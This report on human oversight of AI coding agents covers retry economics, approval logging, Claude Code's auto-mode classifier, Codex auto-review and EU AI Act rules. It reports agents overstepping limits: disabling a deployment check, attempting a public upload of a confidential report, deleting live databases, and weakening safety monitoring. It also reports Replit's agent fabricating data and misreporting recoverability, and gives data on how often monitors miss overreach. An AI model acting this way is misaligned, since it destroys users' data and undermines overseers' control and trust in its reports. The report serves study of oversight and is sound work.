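Suppose each attempt is correct 70% of the time, and the check passes every correct result and 10% of the wrong ones. With one attempt, 70% of tasks pass with a correct result, 3% pass with a wrong one, and 27% fail the check and go to a person.

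Now let the agent make up to five attempts, stopping as soon as one passes. A task reaches a person only if all five fail the check, which happens with probability 0.27⁵, or 0.14%. The share of tasks that end in a wrongly accepted result is

0.03 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.27² + 0.27³ + 0.27⁴) = 4.1%.

Allowing the agent five attempts instead of one cuts the failures people handle from 270 per 1,000 tasks to one or two, with only 11 more wrong results delivered. But those failures were also people's main evidence about the agent. They used to see nine failures for every wrong result they missed, and now they miss about 29 wrong results for every failure they see. A broken tool or a misleading instruction that would have come up several times a day may now go unnoticed for weeks.

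The result is much worse for a task the agent cannot do at all. Every attempt is wrong but has a 10% chance of passing the check, so allowing five attempts instead of one raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 10% to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

The 4.1% figure assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure on one says nothing about the next. This is often unrealistic, because a task that defeats an agent once is probably harder than average. At the other extreme, suppose the agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks and can never do the other 30%. With one attempt, the numbers are the same as before, so a trial run without retries would not reveal the difference. With five, they diverge:

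| Arrangement | Right | Wrongly accepted | Reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| Up to five, independent | 95.8% | 4.1% | 0.14% |
| Up to five, 30% of tasks impossible | 70% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Up to five, all identical | 70% | 3% | 27% |

In the third row, retries produce no additional right results, and every task that no longer reaches a person ends in a mistake. In the last row, the agent repeats the same answer and the check gives the same result, so retries only add cost. Real agents probably fall between these cases.

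Improving the check helps more than limiting retries. If the check passes only 1% of wrong results, five independent attempts lead to a wrong acceptance in about 0.4% of tasks. For an impossible task, the chance of a wrong acceptance falls from 41% to 4.9%. Limiting retries still helps, since the early attempts provide most of the benefit. If attempts are independent, the second cuts the share of tasks that reach a person from 27% to 7.3%, while the fifth cuts it only from 0.5% to 0.14%.

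### The price of a person and the price of another attempt

Model companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, an attempt that reads 40,000 tokens and writes 4,000 costs 30 cents. The same amount buys 36 seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour.

A ten-second approval costs about 8 cents, less than another attempt. Sorting out a failed task takes longer, and if it takes five minutes, it costs $2.50, as much as eight attempts. The person may also be asleep or in a meeting, while the next attempt can start within seconds. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to retry failed work than to remove a quick approval, unless approvals are very frequent or waiting for them is costly.

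Whether retries save money depends on why the attempts fail. For 1,000 tasks with independent attempts, the agent makes about 368 extra attempts, which cost $110, and people handle 269 fewer failures, which saves $671. The company saves $561 overall but gets 11 more wrong results, so retrying pays if each wrong result costs less than about $51. A badly formatted summary could easily cost less than that, but a wrong payment could not.

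If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the agent makes about 929 extra attempts, which cost $279. People handle 93 fewer failures, which saves $232. The company loses money before it pays for the 93 additional wrong results. But a manager who tracks only how many tasks reach a person would see that number fall by a third and might count the retries as a success.

Cheaper models make retries more attractive. At a tenth of the price, the extra attempts in the impossible-task example would cost $28, and the company would appear to save about $204. If the cheaper model were equally good, the number of wrong results would be the same.

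Unlimited retries can become expensive. With Temporal's default intervals, a step that kept failing would run about 870 times in a day. At 30 cents an attempt, that would cost $261, as much as nearly nine hours of a person's time. Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* recommends a cap when each attempt uses a paid service. If the developer has arranged for a person to be told of the last failure, a cap set to control costs also determines when that person first hears of the problem.

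### What a log has to record

After a successful retry in Temporal, the program resumes "as if the failure never occurred". To keep the history short, Temporal does not record the start of a step until the step has succeeded or finally failed. According to Temporal, the entry then includes the number of attempts but only the most recent failure. If the first four attempts failed for different reasons, the entry omits three of them. LangGraph discards whatever a failed attempt wrote to the agent's state, which prevents half-finished work from causing further errors but also removes some evidence.

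Temporal's *Retry Alerting via Metrics* describes how a payment service can be down for hours while the software retries without alerting anyone, and the engineers learn of it from a customer. The page recommends incrementing a counter whenever a step exceeds a set number of attempts, such as five, and alerting someone when the counter rises quickly. With the default intervals, a step that fails immediately each time reaches its sixth attempt after 31 seconds. The threshold has to be above the normal level of brief faults, or staff will get too many alerts and start to ignore them.

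An alert like this detects long outages. It would never go off in the example above, because the agent stops after five attempts, and it cannot detect a wrong result that has passed the check. A company that wants to find those needs a fuller log:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The output or error of every attempt, and the check's verdict | Failures that a later success would hide |
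| Which attempt produced the accepted result | Whether later attempts are less reliable |
| Any change of model or tool, and any skipped step | Work of lower quality or narrower scope |
| Whether a person, a rule, a program or a timeout decided each approval | Approvals that nobody gave |
| What the approver saw, and when they answered | Hasty or outdated decisions |
| Outside actions without a confirmation | Possible double payments |
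| The time and cost of all attempts | Retries that cost more than they save |

Approval records can easily fail to show whether a person made the decision. HiveMQ suggests that when rules require a recorded human decision, the timeout should reject the action, because the record then shows a refusal even if nobody responded. An auditor counting refusals would need to know which ones came from a person. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* avoids some of this confusion by recording the approver's name, reason and time of decision, and by giving timeouts their own status.

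Someone still has to read the log, and they can use the attempt numbers to decide where to start. If attempts are independent, about 4% of accepted results are wrong, regardless of which attempt passed. If 30% of tasks are impossible, 4% of the results accepted on the first attempt are wrong, and every result accepted after a retry is wrong. A person who checked 20 of the results accepted after a retry would expect to find about one mistake in the first case and 20 in the second. At five minutes per result, the check would cost $50.

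## Coding agents that improvised after a failed step

Before a delivery drone takes off, someone has chosen the height at which it will fly home if its radio link fails, and engineers can test that return hundreds of times. Developers likewise write an agent framework's retries and timeouts in advance. But unlike the drone, a coding agent can also improvise. When a command fails, the language model reads the error message and generates a different command, possibly one that no engineer considered.

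Improvising after a failed step is often useful. If a software package won't install, the agent may find a version that does, and the programmer is glad not to be interrupted. But nobody has reviewed the new action, and the agent can do as much damage as its access allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy.

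### A failed upload at Anthropic

A Claude Code agent at Anthropic tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked the attempt, so the report stayed private. Claude Code then asked the user what to do.

Publishing the report would have made it available to whoever needed it, so the fallback would have completed the task in a narrow sense. But it would also have broken confidentiality, a requirement the user had probably never stated because an internal drive normally ensures it.

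In Manual mode, a person would have seen the command before it ran. Anthropic had made the classifier the default for its own staff, and it has publicly described its economic motive. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the change lets agents work longer without interruption, and business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. Some of that difference may be because more productive programmers choose the feature.

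Someone who approved prompts out of habit might have missed the public destination that a careful reader would have noticed. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session with one clearly dangerous command among the prompts, only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic therefore removed an unreliable safeguard when it took the person out of this decision, and the user still got to decide after the classifier blocked the action.

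### Three cases without a known economic motive

#### The skipped deployment check

Anthropic adapted another example from its internal incident log to illustrate what its classifier should block. A command to deploy software failed an automatic check, and the agent ran the command again with the check turned off. Anthropic does not mention any harm or say whether a person was approving the agent's actions at the time.

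The agent changed the step on its second attempt instead of simply retrying it, so success would have shown only that the check was no longer running. The check was an automatic stop that could have alerted a person to the problem, and the agent removed it without any company deciding to save money. OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

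An engineer who had just seen the check fail would probably have refused the second command, but someone who saw only that command, after dozens of harmless ones, could easily have taken it for a routine retry. An approval prompt that also showed the failed check would make this mistake less likely.

#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent on the software platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent had fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

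The cause is less certain than in the other cases. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked". But a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action. A failed step may have started the episode, but the agent's statement is poor evidence of that.

Lemkin had tried to create an intervention point by telling the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", but this was only an instruction to the model and did not block a command that disregarded it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. She later explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had lost the instruction,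 according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW.

Lemkin's project lacked a check that the software enforced, though nobody seems to have removed a working check to save money. With one, the agent would have had to wait for Lemkin, who was away from the project at the time. He would almost certainly have refused to let it delete a live database during a freeze.

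The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, and he seems to have believed it. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's answer alone, he might have lost recoverable data.

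#### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used an access token from an unrelated file to do this. The volume held the live database and its backups.

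The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Information Age reports that Railway later recovered the missing data.

Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted the volume immediately and without asking for confirmation. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any command with a valid token. A confirmation request would stall these scripts because nobody is there to answer it. The design made sense for scripts, which run only commands a programmer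 wrote beforehand, but it gave the same access to agents that make up their next command without that prior review.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains. He says that every Railway token carried full powers, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Other people criticised PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied that he had not given it access and that the agent had found it.

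ICAEW reports that Crane was monitoring the agent during the deletion, though he does not mention this in his own post. Watching would have helped little because the deletion took nine seconds. He also does not say whether he had set Cursor to request approval for commands. An approval prompt might have failed too, because the command identified the volume by a string of characters that did not show that it was live. Someone who believed the agent was working on a test copy could have approved the command. They would have been much more likely to refuse if the prompt had included a warning that the command would delete the live database and all its backups.

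A 48-hour undo period would have worked even without a prompt, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway has since extended the undo period to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. The agent does not have to wait, so this intervention point requires little more than two days of storage. It can't help with every improvised action, however, since nobody can reliably take back a confidential report once it is public.

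### Why a workaround can pay better than a question

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its code passes the tests for a task. If finishing a task earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and stopping to ask earns *a*, training favours a workaround whenever its probability of success, *p*, is greater than *a*. If asking earns nothing, training favours even a workaround with a 5% chance of success.

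Penalties for harm can reverse this. If the workaround causes harm with probability h and the harm costs L points, training favours it only when

p − hL > a.

With p at 5%, h at 10% and L at 2 points, the left side is −0.15, so asking is better even if asking earns nothing. But a training task usually has no rental customers who can lose their bookings, and its tests may not check for damage elsewhere. In that case, L is effectively zero. Benchmarks can create the same incentive not to ask because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asked.

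Instructions can add to the pressure. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic tells Claude Code to look for a safer route instead of stopping to wait for the user, but also not to work around the block. This keeps one mistaken refusal from ending a long session. If an upload fails, another internal drive might be a sensible alternative. But the agent has to distinguish a legitimate alternative from a prohibited one, often without knowing why the first attempt failed.

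Training can also reward a model for asking. Trinh and colleagues did this with their smaller model, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

### How often agents stop to ask

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they cannot finish a task without outside help. They took 102 software repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and introduced faults such as a read-only file system. For each fault, they defined the evidence that would show an agent it needed help, then recorded when the agent had collected it. They tested eight models from five families, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

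In 98.6% of runs where a fault required outside help, the agents had enough evidence to stop, on average after about 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs continued until they reached the limit. The agents could have stopped at any time and reported that they could not verify their work. In 3.9% of runs, they attempted something the researchers classed as unsafe, always after they had enough evidence to stop.

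Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Ended within ten steps of having enough evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe attempt after that point | 3.9% | 0.7% |

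Much of the persistence therefore came from how the researchers had set up the agent, and a company can change that setup without retraining the model. Escalation also used less computing, saving about 21 tool calls per run. But someone has to read each request, and about a quarter of them left out information the reader needed, usually about what the agent had already done.

The models differed greatly. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached the limit even without the tool, while the smallest model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. The tool also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them from one version of GPT-5.6, agents handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

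How often an agent asks also depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, asked about 61% of the missing pieces of information in the database tasks that Trinh and colleagues designed. In their software tasks, it asked about only 35%, and only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. A company that simply told this agent to ask more might get more interruptions without many more useful questions.

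Data from ordinary use are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and a request like that could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Another 11% were requests for approval before an action.

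Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the numbers. Complex tasks also contain more to ask about. If a simple task has one gap and the agent asks about it 20% of the time, while a complex task has ten gaps and the agent asks about each 5% of the time, it asks on average 0.2 questions per simple task and 0.5 per complex one. The agent asks more questions on complex tasks even though it asks about a smaller share of the gaps, so Anthropic's data and the two benchmarks can both be right.

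People also check complex work less. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some apparent human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the calls seemed irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. Requiring approval for those alone would interrupt an agent about once in 125 actions. As Crane argues, the service that receives the command would have to enforce the requirement, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may see no reason to ask for approval.

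## Claude Code's auto mode: replacing the human approver with a classifier

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before it edited a file or ran a shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in March 2026, at first as a research preview for teams that opted in.

Auto mode passes these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. Anthropic says recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

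### Why people stopped reading the prompts

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

The ways users avoided the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python program. For these users, the realistic alternative to a classifier was often no check.

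Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired, short on time or overloaded with information. This approval fatigue makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. A tool that learned from those approvals might treat a hurried click as a sign that the user trusted the agent.

The prompts were also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some had both problems.

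### What experienced users do instead

Manual approval was still the default at the time of Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops. Turns typically took 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

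Anthropic attributes this to closer monitoring but acknowledges other possible explanations. For example, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may approve each action partly because the default settings require it.

The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons specifically concerned danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who gave similar answers. Of these, 65% said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34% who did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

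Anthropic argues from its study that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study supports the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, because it did not measure how many harmful actions people caught by approving each action or by watching the agent instead.

### How the classifier decides

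Many actions skip the classifier. The agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, because programmers can usually inspect and undo those edits later. Actions allowed by narrow rules that the user has written also skip review. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands through. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web access and changes to files outside the project.

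It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only if it flags an action does the second stage reason about it in more detail. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
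| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic faced the same trade-off inside the classifier as it had with human approval, and accepted more risk to reduce interruptions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the results of the actions, which protects it from misleading text in files or on web pages but removes some useful evidence. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

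In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not clearly authorise overwriting its history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions.

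The limit of three still allows harm. If an agent makes three different overreaching attempts and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Most agents would not keep overreaching, since Anthropic says they usually find a safer way or ask.

Auto mode removes other intervention points besides approvals. It nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. In March, unattended runs ended when they reached the limit, so someone would eventually notice, but Anthropic has since let such runs continue.

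### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor and showed each of them one planted dangerous command. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
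|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. If people had been as good at spotting the commands that the classifier missed as they were overall, they would have refused about 16 of them. They seem to have noticed mainly the most obviously dangerous commands, which the classifier caught anyway.

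One extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands is expensive. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person paid $30 an hour spends two seconds on each prompt. Each extra catch takes about 1.8 million prompts and costs around $29,000. A careful reviewer who spent ten seconds on each prompt and caught 80% of what the classifier missed would cost about $9,500 per catch. That could be worth paying to protect a live database, but not a folder of test files.

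People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to the one in the older complacency experiments. The classifier's rate stayed the same. In a session of 200 prompts, a person who caught 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards would catch about 8% overall.

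### How far the result applies

The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because they were working on someone else's project in a test environment, where a deleted file would not affect them. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, and would be better able to tell that a command was out of place. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

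People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

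This is over four times the testers' rate, but the task was easier. There were only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Together, the results suggest that people can judge an agent's actions reasonably well when the prompts are few and clear, but most programmers don't encounter them that way.

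The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they may also have been easier to catch than real overreach, which is often ambiguous. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases, or about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic had also tuned the classifier's first stage on the same cases, which could make the results look better than they would on new ones.

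Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and they may well choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

The choice of work alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 20% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and 0.5% of other flagged sessions, regardless of the mode. If 30% of the flagged manual sessions involve live systems but only 10% of the flagged auto mode sessions do, the harm rates are 6.35% for manual mode and 2.45% for auto mode. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

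Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports 25% more pull requests among business customers who use auto mode, and that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Suppose an agent used to work for two minutes before needing 30 seconds of attention, so that one programmer could serve five agents. With 18 minutes between interruptions, the same programmer could serve 37.

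Few programmers could review the output of 37 agents, but they can still benefit on a smaller scale. An engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, runs three or four sessions at once. He also left an agent working from 10 pm to 5 am and had three pull requests in the morning. With manual approval, it would have stopped at its first permission prompt until he woke up.

### Would fewer, larger checks work better?

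Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual actions. This seems to support replacing many small prompts with a few larger decisions, as some products already do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which a person approves one overall plan, and notes that the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished pull request.

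The gap between 39% and 3% could exist even if people pay no more attention to plans, because a plan combines many decisions and a user may reject all of it over one step. If a plan contains 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach. Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

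Yan's experiment tests this more directly. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten, including all the overreach, to the person. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that reviewed all 18, but they blocked slightly less of the overreach, 53.9%. Their prompts were harder on average, which could explain the extra time. The drop from 18 prompts to ten may also be too small to show much about someone who faces hundreds.

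A third group made even larger decisions by setting standing rules, before the day began, for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved most of the overreach when prompted, and blocked only about 40% of it overall. Yan did not isolate the cause, but having set the rules may have made people more comfortable approving requests.

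A plan also cannot list what the agent will do when a step fails. Any reviewer would have approved "Upload the report to the internal drive", and the danger at Anthropic came from what the agent improvised after its first attempt failed. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan normally also turns on auto mode, so after one approval the classifier decides whether to allow any action the plan left out.

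Careful review of the finished code does not fill this gap either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the code the reviewer sees.

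Plan review thus seems useful for checking that the agent has understood the task, which is also the most common reason developers give for stepping in. Catching a harmful action requires a separate check at the moment of the action, and improving the prompt may help more there than enlarging it. Developers who examined the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands, though they may just be more careful in general.

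### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI added a similar feature, auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can edit certain files but has no network access, and it needs approval only to act outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when the feature is on, a second agent decides on those requests, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users can run it without auto mode, or auto mode without it.

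Automatic review interrupts people far less often than manual approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the rejections and asked the user after the other three.

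Answering 720 prompts at ten seconds each would take a person two hours, or $60 at $30 an hour. If the person took five minutes to notice each prompt, the agent would also stand idle for 60 hours, compared with 15 minutes for three prompts. The economic pressure to remove these prompts therefore comes mainly from the delays, as it does when a robotaxi blocks a lane while waiting for advice.

The Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in a set of artificial cases, a figure not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security, and they do not expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Their testers also found ways to mislead it, and it does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox.

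### What independent researchers found

The first outside evaluation of auto mode produced much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the goal was clear but the user had not specified what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

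Ji and colleagues point out that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because they chose cases much harder than ordinary work. They tested the spring 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. They still found a weakness, because people often give agents vague instructions.

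*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, found that auto mode modestly reduced harm. On 682 programming tasks that each carried a risk of harm, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In a second set of 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference that could be due to chance. Both the agent and the classifier used models from other companies, so the figures do not describe Anthropic's product.

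They also built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the approving model the resulting changes, and discards the copy if the model rejects them. Replacing Claude Code's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. The approver had mainly lacked information about what the command would do, and the uninformative prompts had left people without that information too. Caper cannot undo effects on outside services, so the trial copy has to stay offline.

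The evidence on deliberate attacks is mixed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode failed. The software developer Simon Willison responded that he wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher succeeded in most of a small number of attempts later in August.

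### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. In March it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Some users follow this advice. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command by hand when a session touches live systems. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggests he may be unusual. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved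 some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

The advice also depends on the user recognising in advance that a task is high-stakes. PocketOS lost its live database during a routine task in a test environment, the kind of task for which few people would think to leave auto mode. The classifier's default rules offer some protection in such cases by blocking production deployments and the destruction of important resources that the agent did not create, but the classifier can miss these actions.

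Users can instead write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before particular commands, even in auto mode, so nobody has to remember to change modes first. The engineer at Nuro and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, both keep a human check on messages to other people. A company could add the same check for deployments and deletions. A programmer who sees three prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 300.

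## Laws that require human oversight of AI

A software company can usually decide whether a person or a classifier approves an agent's actions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits that choice for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education. A coding agent normally falls outside this class, and driverless vehicles have their own approval rules. A general-purpose model can still count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

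### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
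- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Each of these applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take.

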